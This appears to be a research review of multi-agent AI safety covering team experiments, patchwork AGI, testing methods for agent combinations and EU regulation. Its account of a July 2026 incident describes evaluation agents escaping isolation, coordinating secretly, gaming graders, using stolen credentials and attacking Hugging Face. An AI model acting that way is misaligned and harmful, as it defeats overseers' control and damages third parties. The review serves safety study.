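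Teams produce more text, but its effect on the graders is unlikely to explain the gap, because the graders summarized each proposal before scoring it and the software scores came from running the code. Agents might also lose sight of a goal during long tasks, and neither study held the length of the agents' transcripts constant. However, the single agent had the whole task in one transcript, so this problem should have affected it at least as much as the coders.

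Neither study equalized the total computing used, although Shen and colleagues allowed the single agent more iterations on the software tasks. This mainly weakens the claim that teams are more effective. *PACE* (2026) pools 474 comparisons in which the single model could make several attempts or had a budget matched to the team's, and teams scored slightly lower on average.

Extra compute could also widen the ethics gap if a team uses it to try more designs and keeps the most profitable one. But when Shen and colleagues ran each system 50 times on the software tasks, most of the cheapest sepsis programs still came from teams. The lead's benefit can't be due to the number of agents, because teams with and without a lead both had nine.

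*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) raises a different objection, that none of these studies establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. That is true, so the experiments can't show perfect alignment being lost. They do show that how a model behaves alone can be a poor guide to how several copies of it will behave together.

### Group size, language and hidden coordinators

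A larger team can fail more often even if its members behave no differently. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), teams had two to ten agents and succeeded only if every agent acted correctly. With one model, each agent in a team of ten was right 96 percent of the time, and the team succeeded 68.9 percent of the time. Independent errors would predict almost the same result:

$$0.96^{10} \approx 0.665.$$

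A falling success rate is not enough to show that agents in larger groups take less responsibility. Paliskara and colleagues found a more direct sign of this. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. However, they used different scenarios for different team sizes, so size may not be the only cause.

Hiroki Fukui ran two experiments that assigned conditions in advance, so they can support causal claims, but only about the words the agents used. In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026), teams of five agents had a visible leader, a hidden coordinator who edited their messages, or neither. An index based on keywords and private monologue was about one standard deviation higher with a hidden coordinator than with a visible leader. Fukui calls this "dissociation",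 but it doesn't measure harm. In a separate code review, every team appeared to find at least one planted error. However, the scoring again relied on keywords and registered hits in all 60 reviews of documents without planted errors, so it could have missed real differences between teams.

The second experiment, in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026), varied how many agents in a group of ten had ethical instructions. Giving more agents these instructions lowered an index of "collective pathology" in English and raised it in Japanese. The two languages used separate keyword lists, so their scores are hard to compare. The published method also standardizes the counts within each condition and language. Taken literally, this would set every condition's average to zero and leave no difference to report, so the reversal needs independent replication.

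### When agents check one another

Several agents could also be safer than one, because they can catch each other's mistakes. In *RedDebate*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025) had models criticize one another's answers, which substantially reduced unsafe outputs. Saving the lessons for later use reduced them further. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), an independent critic improved agents' work on two software benchmarks under all four designs tested, and total costs rose by at most 25 percent. Asking an agent to recheck its own work achieved less for the extra money. In the paper's examples, the critic tried a case that the agent had overlooked and gave the agent a failing test to fix.

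Reviewers can also fail almost completely to tell correct work from incorrect work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong because the author had relied on a false assumption. Seven lenient reviewers accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong code, while three strict ones rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct code. The stricter reviewers mostly rejected more code whether it was correct or not. When reviewers saw a correct and a wrong version of the same work by the same author, they judged both correctly in only 4 to 19 percent of cases.

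Models tend to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the overlap is greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two models that both got a question wrong on one leaderboard chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If three wrong answers were equally likely to be chosen, they would match 33 percent of the time by chance. The same paper found that two reviews by one model shared 52 percent of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37 to 46 percent. Using a second model therefore reduces the overlap somewhat, but much of it remains.

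Agents can also abandon a correct answer because others disagree. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, told models that other models had endorsed a wrong answer. With two such peers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 100 to 43 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the wrong answer. The peers existed only in the prompt, so the experiment measures how models respond to reported agreement, not to real discussion. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) studied real debates and found that adding a weaker agent could leave the final answers worse than if the agents had never talked.

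*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that review needs both different models and a written specification. A reviewer who has only the code can check whether it is consistent, but not whether it does what the client wanted. This is consistent with the case of the successful critic, whose failing tests gave the agent evidence independent of the critic's opinion.

It may also help explain why review helped so little in the team experiments. Srinivasan and colleagues tried dedicated reviewers, coders reviewing one another, and review by the project manager. None reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Reviewers approved one piece of work at a time, whereas the safety lead was responsible for the finished program. On the sepsis task, someone had to run all the pieces together to see how many patients the program would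 miss.

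## Whether many agents can do what none can do alone

The agents in these teams had the skills their tasks required, and the experiments measured how they used those skills. Another question is whether a larger population can reach outcomes that no single member has the skill to reach. If it can, a developer cannot rule out serious harm from the population by showing that each agent is too weak to cause it alone.

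### The patchwork hypothesis

Most safety methods assume that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, will be a single model that its developer can test. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that general ability may instead first appear in a network of narrower agents that pass work to one another. They call this patchwork AGI.

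In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One searches for company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyze trends, and an orchestrator assigns the work and writes up the results.

The hypothesis assumes that agents have complementary skills or tools and can find one another and exchange work, which shared communication standards make easier. It also assumes that using cheap specialists costs less than using one powerful model for everything. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network stays sparse and patchwork AGI arrives later, but if it becomes almost free, the network could grow faster than the safeguards. The change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduces a much better program for dividing up work.

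The clearest evidence against the hypothesis would be a single model that reached general ability before any network did. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could not yet complete software tasks that take a person three hours. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the more one agent can do alone, the less a network can add. It would also count against the hypothesis if networks helped only by giving agents access to one another's tools. In the financial example, a single agent with all the tools might write the report just as well.

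Patchwork AGI could be hard to recognize because no single system would pass a test of general ability. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for networks that routinely solve tasks none of their members can, across a wide range of subjects. They also suggest looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. A network that hires people for narrow jobs would still count as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, provided the agents set the goals. This makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since people could fill any gap in the agents' skills.

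Their proposed safeguards have four layers:

| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Design of the market in which agents trade work | limits on outside access, verified identities, deposits that agents lose if they cause harm, automatic pauses |
| Minimum standards for each agent | resistance to attack, a reliable way to stop it |
| Monitoring | tracking of system-wide risks, trained human overseers |
| Regulation | legal liability, insurance, international standards |

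One of the market rules would separate capabilities that are dangerous together. Agents that run code could not directly contact agents with access to data, and would have to send their requests through a slow, monitored gateway.

The paper reports no tests of these safeguards. Tomašev and colleagues say the layers work well together only if their weaknesses are largely unrelated, which is doubtful where several layers rely on AI judges, since models tend to share errors. They also acknowledge that a sealed market would be safer but less useful, because its economic value comes from affecting the outside world.

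### Skills, attempts and discoveries

A group of agents can achieve more than a single agent can by combining different skills, making more attempts, or sharing discoveries. Conjunctive rules describe the first case, and removing one essential skill is enough to prevent it.

More attempts help even if the agents are identical and never communicate. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

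$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success is about 10 percent in ten attempts, about 50 percent in 69, and about 95 percent in 300. Someone who tests the agent once will probably conclude that it can't do the task, while someone who runs 300 copies will probably see it succeed. A low success rate is therefore an unreliable basis for calling an agent incapable.

Such rare successes are hard to rule out by testing. A developer who sees 300 failures in a row can be 95 percent confident only that the success rate is below about 1 percent. To keep the chance of any success among 10,000 agents below 5 percent, the rate would have to be less than about 1 in 195,000. Showing this with the same confidence would take about 580,000 failures in a row.

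The calculation can also exaggerate the danger. A score of 1 percent could mean that the agent always solves one task in a hundred and never the others, in which case repetition adds nothing. Copies of one model often make the same mistakes, so real attempts are rarely independent. Someone also has to recognize the successful attempt, which is easier for a computer-checked proof than for a business plan.

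Sharing discoveries can help far more than repetition. Suppose a task requires three discoveries, in any order, and each agent has a 10 percent chance of making each one. An isolated agent makes all three with probability $0.1^3 = 0.001$, so the chance that at least one of 30 isolated agents succeeds is about 3 percent. If the 30 agents pool what they find, only one of them has to make each discovery, and the chance of success is

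$$\left(1 - 0.9^{30}\right)^3 \approx 0.88.$$

The 30 agents do the same amount of work in both cases. But a single agent that tried 30 times for each discovery and kept notes would also succeed 88 percent of the time, though it would take longer. A fair test of what combining agents adds would therefore compare the group with the best single agent that has the same tools and total computing. Comparing the group with one ordinary attempt mixes the benefit of working together with the benefit of using more computing.

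A developer who only wants to know whether harm could occur has to count all three effects, regardless of what a single agent could have done with the same budget. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because cutting the connections between agents stops them from sharing discoveries but doesn't reduce the number of attempts.

### Where groups gain and where they lose

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) came close to a fair comparison between single agents and groups in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, giving single agents and groups of up to four the same tools, instructions and maximum total number of steps.

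The groups had four arrangements. In the independent one, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers together. In the centralized one, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked it. In the decentralized one, all the agents debated, and a hybrid combined an orchestrator with some direct discussion. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with the best and worst arrangements, all in percent:

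| Task | Single agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | +81 | +57 |
| Web research | 31.8 | +9 | −35 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | +6 | −11 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | +2 | −19 |
| Software repairs | 52.2 | −2 | −15 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | −39 | −70 |

The average change across all tasks and arrangements was −0.3 percent, but individual results differed greatly. Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings. The Minecraft tasks require a short series of steps in order. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, both unnecessary jobs, and used up its budget on messages.

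The financial result supports part of the patchwork hypothesis, since groups did much better on a task very like the one Tomašev and colleagues describe. But every agent had access to the same tools, so the gain came from dividing the work rather than from different skills. Some of it may also come from extra computation, because Kim and colleagues estimate that groups used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process), although the maximum number of steps was equal. The groups' losses on other tasks are more striking given that they used more tokens there too.

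Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents usually stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. This is a rough guide because it rests on only six kinds of task. On office tasks, the single agent was well above that level, but the best group still gained a little. On command-line tasks, the single agent was well below that level, but most of the possible gain did not appear.

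The study's most dramatic figure concerns the spread of errors. Kim and colleagues report that independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized groups. This does not mean that independent groups failed 17 times as often. The figure estimates the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced. Independent groups succeeded 37.0 percent of the time on average and single agents 46.6 percent, so the ratio of their failure rates was

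$$\frac{100 - 37.0}{100 - 46.6} \approx 1.18.$$

The independent agents also never communicated, so errors could not have passed between them. The program that joined their answers did not check them or choose the best one, so this arrangement is a poor test of repeated attempts, which help only if someone picks out the successes. Once the analysis accounted for other features of the groups, the amplification figure did not help predict which groups succeeded.

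Larger groups can also become inefficient. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured token use as agents were added to teams that build applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and then rose, while total use kept growing. These measurements don't show that larger groups succeed less often.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents formed without anyone intending it, while OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but some found a way to leave messages on an internal service, and many went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

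*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help late on July 8. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the message board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

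Most agents were trying to learn how the evaluation graded them, so that they could pass without solving their tasks as intended. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 cited this in their written reasoning, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. An AI model sorted these reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check its work in detail.

More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined the attack, though some may have done so only briefly. The investigators describe one agent that refused entirely because it judged the activity malicious. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

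The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of this material, although about 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. They caught Sol making mistakes and describing bad behavior too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 96 transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, apparently as small tests.

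OpenAI set the dates and agreed on the questions in advance, and it could remove confidential details from the report. The investigators could not run new tests on the internal research model behind about 95 percent of the agents. The totals are probably more reliable than the explanations of why agents acted as they did. The investigators traced 100 randomly chosen messages and could link 99 to an agent in their transcripts.

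### What sharing added

The attack progressed through discoveries that the agents shared, so each agent could start from what the others had already found. One agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. A day later, the same agent found a way to read private files, another agent reproduced the result, and hundreds of agents switched to the attack. A different agent then ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

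Wijk and colleagues believe that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the group's milestones alone. The best evidence is that several agents tried experiments that could end their own runs, sometimes under pressure from agents whose job was to recruit volunteers. If an agent's run ended, the other agents could still use the result, which a lone agent could not have done. In the earlier calculation, one agent with good notes could match a group that shared its discoveries, but that agent would have to keep running to use its notes.

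The investigators caution that they had no experiment to test this judgment, and that it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped and how much it distracted. Agents overwrote one another's work, ignored requests to pause and acted on false predictions. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a plan, then went ahead.

The agents also gained nothing on the evaluation. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), they spent days trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the evaluation did not include. The group had become much better at breaking into computers but no better at its assigned task, so a test that measured only scores would have missed the change.

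The incident gives little support to the idea that general ability will come from combining agents with different skills, because nearly all the agents were copies of one model. But they did divide the work among themselves. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. This supports a narrower claim by Tomašev and colleagues that agents could organize themselves without an appointed orchestrator.

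### What single agents were already disposed to do

Agents were already misbehaving before they were in contact with each other. On May 8, two months before the attack, an agent in training had a task that depended on files it could not reach. According to OpenAI's technical report, it tried to break through its restrictions to get online and failed. The agents had no message board at that point. On May 13, another agent looked for a missing file using a Hugging Face credential that someone had exposed on the internet.

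By May 26, agents had gotten online, partly by using information from an early message board. The board may explain why they succeeded after the earlier failure, but other agents had also been probing the same service in the meantime, and the record doesn't show whether shared discoveries or more attempts led to the success.

OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training then reinforced this behavior. Unauthorized communication between agents also increased. OpenAI thinks this communication began when agents applied habits from tasks where they were supposed to work together.

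Impossible tasks gave the agents more opportunities to act on these habits. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. Repeated attempts at an impossible task never produce a real solution, but each attempt is another chance to find a way to cheat.

Many of the agents were willing to break the rules on their own, so the incident is not a clean case of safe agents becoming unsafe together. Their isolation and limited ability had done most to limit the harm, and the message board made them less isolated and more capable.

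It also seems to have affected what agents were willing to do. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Another hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, and a third posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. These are individual cases. The investigators could not compare them with agents that never found the board, because OpenAI selected nearly all the transcripts by searching for agents that used it.

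OpenAI could have intervened before the attack. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents that were using the internal service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service after an outage, which erased the messages. It restarted the evaluations on July 7, and within a day agents had found a new way to communicate, so removing one channel achieved little while the agents were still disposed to look for another.

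## How to test a combination of agents

The July 2026 investigation lacked a comparison with agents that had never used the message board. A developer who plans a test in advance can include this comparison. When a group of agents causes harm, the developer needs to find out whether the combination caused it or one agent would have caused the same harm alone, because separating the agents helps only in the first case.

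### Four kinds of failure

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 197 works on the security of systems with several language-model agents. They label failures by what the interaction between agents contributed:

- An **inherited** failure is about as common without the interaction.
- An **amplified** failure could happen without the interaction, which makes it more likely, more widespread, longer-lasting or more damaging.
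- A **composition-induced** failure appears only when agents or steps come together.
- A **structurally multi-agent** failure violates a property that exists only between agents, such as the independence of two votes.

Earlier cases fit these labels, though the classification here is not Yang and colleagues' own:

| Label | Example | Without the link |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | Claude Opus 5 accepts forgery D | 175 errors alone, 173 with a weaker reader |
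| Amplified | Mistral 7B writes flawed code | 17 to 24 percent alone, 50 percent with Claude 3 Opus |
| Composition-induced | The original payroll leak | No leak |
| Structurally multi-agent | Two approvers collude on a payment | Nothing to measure, since one approver cannot collude |

To test for collusion, the developer keeps both approvers and the two-approval rule, and changes only whether the approvers can exchange private messages.

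Whether a failure counts as amplified or composition-induced depends partly on how many times the developer can run each agent alone. An agent that never fails in 300 runs alone could still have a failure rate of 1 percent, so the combination may have amplified a rare failure instead of creating a new one. Sometimes the developer can settle this without more runs. For example, the payroll agent cannot send anything outside the firm, so its failure rate alone is zero.

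### Removing the link

Yang and colleagues recommend running the same tasks with and without the link between the agents. If $r$ is the share of runs that end in failure, then

$$\text{interaction effect} = r_{\text{linked}} - r_{\text{unlinked}}.$$

Suppose the agents fail in 9 percent of runs when linked and 6 percent when not. The interaction effect is 3 percentage points, and the other 6 points are inherited. The developer would need about 1,200 runs of each arrangement to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference this small.

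Cutting a link can change more than the developer intends. If the mail agent finds an empty folder, it may send nothing, and the leak would disappear only because no work was done. A better control keeps the folder and fills it with harmless documents of the same kind. Similarly, Wang and Mannby kept the delegation and changed only the reader, using a second copy of Opus 5.

One link can also substitute for another. If the payroll agent and the mail agent share both a folder and a chat channel, salary data may leak just as often after the developer cuts either one. The developer would have to cut both to see that the links contribute to the leak. The developer also has to confirm that the agents are separate, which OpenAI's were not in July 2026.

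Cutting the channel that carries the salary data could make the office less safe if a reviewer's warnings travel over the same channel. Yang and colleagues note that the same architecture may raise risk with one model or protocol and lower it with another.

Once the developer knows that a link matters, the next step is to find out which of its features matters. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, propose varying one feature at a time, such as what agents can see, the order in which they act, or how much they remember. They used this approach to study herding, in which agents converge on the same choices because of what others do. Their agents read a simulated news feed in which the researchers could change a story's position and number of likes. On a real platform, popular stories often appear near the top, so observation alone could not separate the effect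 of likes from that of position.

### What 44 evaluations left out

Of the 197 works, 44 mainly evaluate the security of multi-agent systems, and Yang and colleagues audited these for the comparisons they included. In 21 works, a comparison with a single agent could have distinguished an inherited failure from an amplified one, but only 6 made that comparison. In 36 works, at least one effect had no meaningful single-agent counterpart, and 12 of these varied the relation between the agents. (Some works belong to both groups.)

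These works show that an attack succeeded against a particular system, but many of them lack a comparison with a single agent, so they cannot show whether the attack would have worked as well against one.

Their results are also hard to compare. Thirteen of the works calculated an attack success rate, but they counted different events. Suppose an attacker targets a team of five agents in 20 separate runs and compromises exactly one agent in 12 of them. The success rate is 60 percent per run but only 12 percent per agent. Yang and colleagues recommend stating the unit and exactly what counts as success.

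Twenty works recorded full transcripts, but only one explicitly mapped which events depended on which. A transcript alone may show that one agent received a malicious message and another later misused a tool, but not that the message led to the misuse. Even a dependency map doesn't prove causation, so Yang and colleagues suggest replaying the run with one step changed or removed.

Of the 44 works, 42 fixed the set of agents before the run began. The other two let agents start new agents, but only under a single administrator. So these evaluations provide little evidence about systems in which agents from different owners join and leave.

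### How many groups there are to test

Ten agents form

$$\binom{10}{2} = 45 \text{ pairs}, \qquad \binom{10}{3} = 120 \text{ triples}, \qquad 2^{10}-1 = 1{,}023 \text{ non-empty groups}.$$

Ten agents can form 1,023 groups, counting single agents, so testing every group 300 times would take about 307,000 runs. Twenty agents can form more than a million groups. The number of ways to connect the agents grows even faster. Ten agents have 45 pairs, and each pair can be linked or not, which gives $2^{45}$ arrangements, or about 35 trillion.

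In a monotone model, every subset of a safe set is safe, so if the full population passes one check, all 1,023 groups of the ten agents are safe. If the full population can reach a forbidden goal, the developer can find a responsible group by removing agents one at a time and putting back any agent whose removal makes the rest safe. After ten checks, the remaining agents can reach the goal together, but could not if any one of them were removed. This search finds only one such group, and there may be others.

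The shortcut fails when some agents block, check or compete with others. An office with a reviewer may pass every test and then leak when the reviewer is offline. Competition can also hide a danger. Suppose the firm's mail server limits how many messages the agents can send each hour, and a newsletter agent usually uses up the limit before the mail agent can send the salaries. Removing the harmless newsletter agent would then allow the mail agent to leak them.

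To find dangers that some agents suppress, the developer of a ten-agent system can test it with each agent left out in turn. This adds only ten arrangements to the test of the full population, and leaving out each pair adds another 45. These tests would catch a danger that one or two agents were suppressing, but they could miss one that appears only when three are absent.

### Measuring a three-way interaction

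A developer who suspects that three features are dangerous together can estimate how much of the risk comes from having all three. Suppose the features are untrusted incoming text ($A$), access to private data ($B$) and a way to send information out ($C$). Here are some invented leak rates:

| Features present | Leak rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Any one | 1% |
| Any two | 2% |
| All three | 30% |

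For a pair, the interaction is the leak rate with both features, minus the rate with each alone, plus the rate with neither:

$$r(AB) - r(A) - r(B) + r(\varnothing) = 2 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 0.$$

Every pair looks safe, and no pair is riskier than its two features would predict. The three-way interaction extends the same method, which mathematicians call inclusion and exclusion. It subtracts the pairs from the triple. Each feature appears in two of the pairs, so this subtracts its individual effect once too often, and the single rates have to be added back:

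$$\begin{aligned} r(ABC) &- r(AB) - r(AC) - r(BC) \\ &+ r(A) + r(B) + r(C) - r(\varnothing) \\ &= 30 - 6 + 3 - 0 = 27. \end{aligned}$$

The individual risks add up to a predicted leak rate of 3 percent, and the remaining 27 percentage points appear only when all three features are present. With 100 runs in each of the eight conditions, the margin of error is about 11 points, so the developer would easily detect this effect. If the true rate with all three features were 5 percent, the interaction would be only 2 points. Reducing the margin of error to 2 points would take about 1,300 runs per condition, or more than 10,000 in total.

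The three-way interaction can be misleading when failures are common. Suppose each of three features independently causes a leak in half of the runs that include it. The leak rate is then 75 percent with any two features and 87.5 percent with all three. The formula gives a three-way interaction of 12.5 percentage points, even though the features do not affect one another. If each feature instead causes a leak in 1 percent of runs, the formula gives an interaction of only one in a million.

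A combination can also be dangerous when the interaction is negative. If any two features together cause leaks in 30 percent of runs and adding the third doesn't raise that rate, the three-way interaction is −57 points. The developer should therefore look at all eight leak rates as well as the interaction.

### A shield against dangerous combinations

*Unsafe Only in Combination* applies this kind of comparison to single agents that use tools. Its test method, CCL-Bench, converts existing security benchmarks into matched versions of the same task that differ in which capabilities the agent has. The developer can then estimate how much of the risk comes from combining untrusted text, private data and an outside channel.

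The proposed defense, an "interaction-barrier shield", relies on the fact that a conjunctive rule can be stopped by removing any one of its conditions. It looks for the least disruptive change that makes a tool call safe. In the payroll office, for example, removing the salaries from an attachment might be less disruptive than blocking the whole email, because the accountant would still get the other documents.

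The shield cut attack success from 27.03 to 1.18 percent, so it prevented about 96 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Agents also did better on context-dependent tasks with the shield than with defenses that track the flow of information.

These figures are averages over benchmark attacks, and an attack designed to get around the shield might succeed more often. The shield also protects only against combinations its designers have included. The tests cover the tools of one agent, so the figures may not hold for several agents, where the untrusted text, private data and outside channel could belong to different owners.

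### Testing the payroll office

A firm with a few agents can combine these methods. It starts by listing what each agent can read, change, send and create, and who can give it instructions. It should also list everything the agents share, such as folders, memory, passwords and the underlying model. Monitoring network traffic and file changes during a trial run can reveal channels the firm forgot, but the firm can't prove that the list is complete.

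The firm then searches the inventory for dangerous combinations. It can compute the closure of all the agents' capabilities, or compare them with a list of forbidden combinations, as Wang and colleagues did with agent skills. The search has to follow information as agents transform it. *ChainCaps* uses the term "permission laundering" for cases in which an agent reads a confidential document, summarizes it and sends the summary outside the firm, passing every permission check. The search can't show how likely a leak is, and many of its warnings will be false alarms. Finding nothing is good evidence of safety only if the inventory and the rules are complete.

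Next, the firm runs the agents in the arrangement it plans to use, alongside controls. It should use invented salaries and a mail server that records messages without delivering them. Suppose it gets these results:

| Arrangement | Leaks in 300 runs |
|---|---|
| Payroll agent alone | 0 |
| Mail agent alone | 0 |
| Both agents, no shared folder | 0 |
| Both agents, mail agent sees only harmless stand-in documents | 0 |
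| Both agents as planned | 21 |
| One agent with both agents' tools | 18 |

The leak is composition-induced, because it needs capabilities from both agents and disappears when the folder no longer contains salary data. The last row shows that replacing the two agents with one would not help much. If the single agent had never leaked, the likely problem would have been that the mail agent did not recognize the summary as confidential, whereas the single agent knew it was handling salaries.

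These runs can't show what would happen with tasks the firm didn't try or with an attacker who studied the office first, and they could miss rare leaks. If the firm counts only outgoing emails, it will also miss private data that passes between the agents and stays in their memory.

The firm has to repeat some of this work whenever something changes. If an eleventh agent joins ten others, it creates 10 new pairs, 45 new triples and 1,024 new groups in all, including the new agent on its own. The firm can repeat the search for dangerous conjunctions and concentrate its new runs on any combinations the search flags.

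The checks a firm should repeat depend on what changed. A new tool or permission can create a new conjunction, so the firm should repeat the search. An update to the underlying model leaves the closure unchanged if the agents' capabilities stay the same, but it may change how often they refuse, so the firm should repeat the runs. It should also repeat them after removing a reviewer, because the closure doesn't reflect a reviewer's protection. If the agents have written contracts, the firm may only need to check that the changed agent still keeps its own. The firm can't know to repeat any of these checks after a change it doesn't know about, such as an update to another company's agent.

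### Why component tests are still useful

Testing each agent alone takes much less work than testing combinations. A marketplace with 200 agents needs 200 component-level evaluations, but it has 19,900 pairs to test. A developer can test an agent once and share the result with every customer, whereas a system-level evaluation applies to one arrangement and may be out of date as soon as somebody changes that arrangement. Component tests are also easier to repeat, because fewer things vary between runs.

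Tests of individual agents catch failures that a combination would inherit, before anyone tests the combination. For example, testing Claude Haiku 4.5 alone would have shown that it was a poor choice of reader for Opus 5.

System-level evaluations also need component results as controls. Without the first two rows of the table above, the firm could not tell whether the leaks were inherited from the individual agents. If one agent's refusal is enough to prevent a harm, testing that refusal in the agent alone can even support a claim about the whole system, provided the agent receives the same kinds of request in use as in the test.

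Component tests are therefore still useful, but they are not enough on their own. *Safety is Non-Compositional* argues against architectures that rely "solely" on guarantees about components. A firm could sensibly test every agent alone, reject those that fail, and reserve the more expensive system-level tests for the arrangements it plans to use.

### What the EU's rules require

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission considers the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models sufficient to cover them. The Commission has described its regulatory thinking on agents as preliminary and has sought outside help with evaluating their safety and security. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* that in April 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still assessing the new risks.

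Two provisions of the Act address interactions between systems, but neither specifies a test of several agents together. In the European Commission's published text, *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those from interaction with people or other systems. *Annex IV* requires technical documentation to describe how a system interacts, or could interact, with other AI systems, where applicable. The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the technology company Sage IT, a 2026 amendment set them to start in December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

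The rules for general-purpose models already apply, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026 (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Developers of the most advanced models can follow the safety chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help demonstrate compliance. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that following the Code creates a presumption that the developer meets the Act's requirements, although under the Code itself adherence is not conclusive evidence.

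The Code lists collusion, poor coordination and conflict with other AI systems among the possible sources of large-scale risk, along with access to other AI models as tools and interactions with other AI systems in general. Developers who sign the Code agree to consider these sources when they identify risks. When they evaluate a model, they must at least match its expected use, for example by giving it equivalent tools and supporting software, and they must include open-ended testing for unexpected behavior and emergent properties.

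Testing several agents together could satisfy these provisions, and for a model meant to work in teams, it is hard to see how else a developer could match the expected use. But the provisions do not name such a test or require a comparison with the link removed. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, reads the Code as requiring developers to evaluate collusion and poor coordination, and to use techniques for safe "ecosystems" of agents. The Code's text does not go that far. It lists collusion and poor coordination as potential sources of risk, and the techniques as example safeguards.

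### Do the rules assume that safety composes?

The Act contains no rule that combining compliant systems produces a safe one. The research blog Failure-First argues that the Act's conformity assessment, the process for showing that a high-risk system meets the requirements, assumes that safety composes, and that Spera's theorem therefore invalidates the assessment. But if the Act relied on that assumption, it would have little reason to require that systems be resilient to interactions or that those interactions be documented.

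The criticism is more convincing as a complaint about missing methods. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the EU AI Act's risk-management rules do not specify how to assess a chain of agents from several providers. Assessing a chain is especially difficult if an agent chooses its sub-agents at runtime, because the original assessment did not cover them.

Parts of the Code also focus on individual models. Developers who use risk tiers to decide whether a model is acceptable must define the tiers by what the model can do, though they may add other measures. The Code waives independent external evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. If those benchmarks test each model alone, they would not show whether the new model behaves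 worse in a team. As a partial safeguard, the developer must also have no reason to expect a materially different risk scenario or a material increase in risk.

Another provision goes further toward joint assessment by allowing a developer to write one safety report for several models if it cannot explain the risks of one without referring to the others. This would suit a strong model and a cheaper sub-agent from the same company, but it does not help when the two come from different companies.

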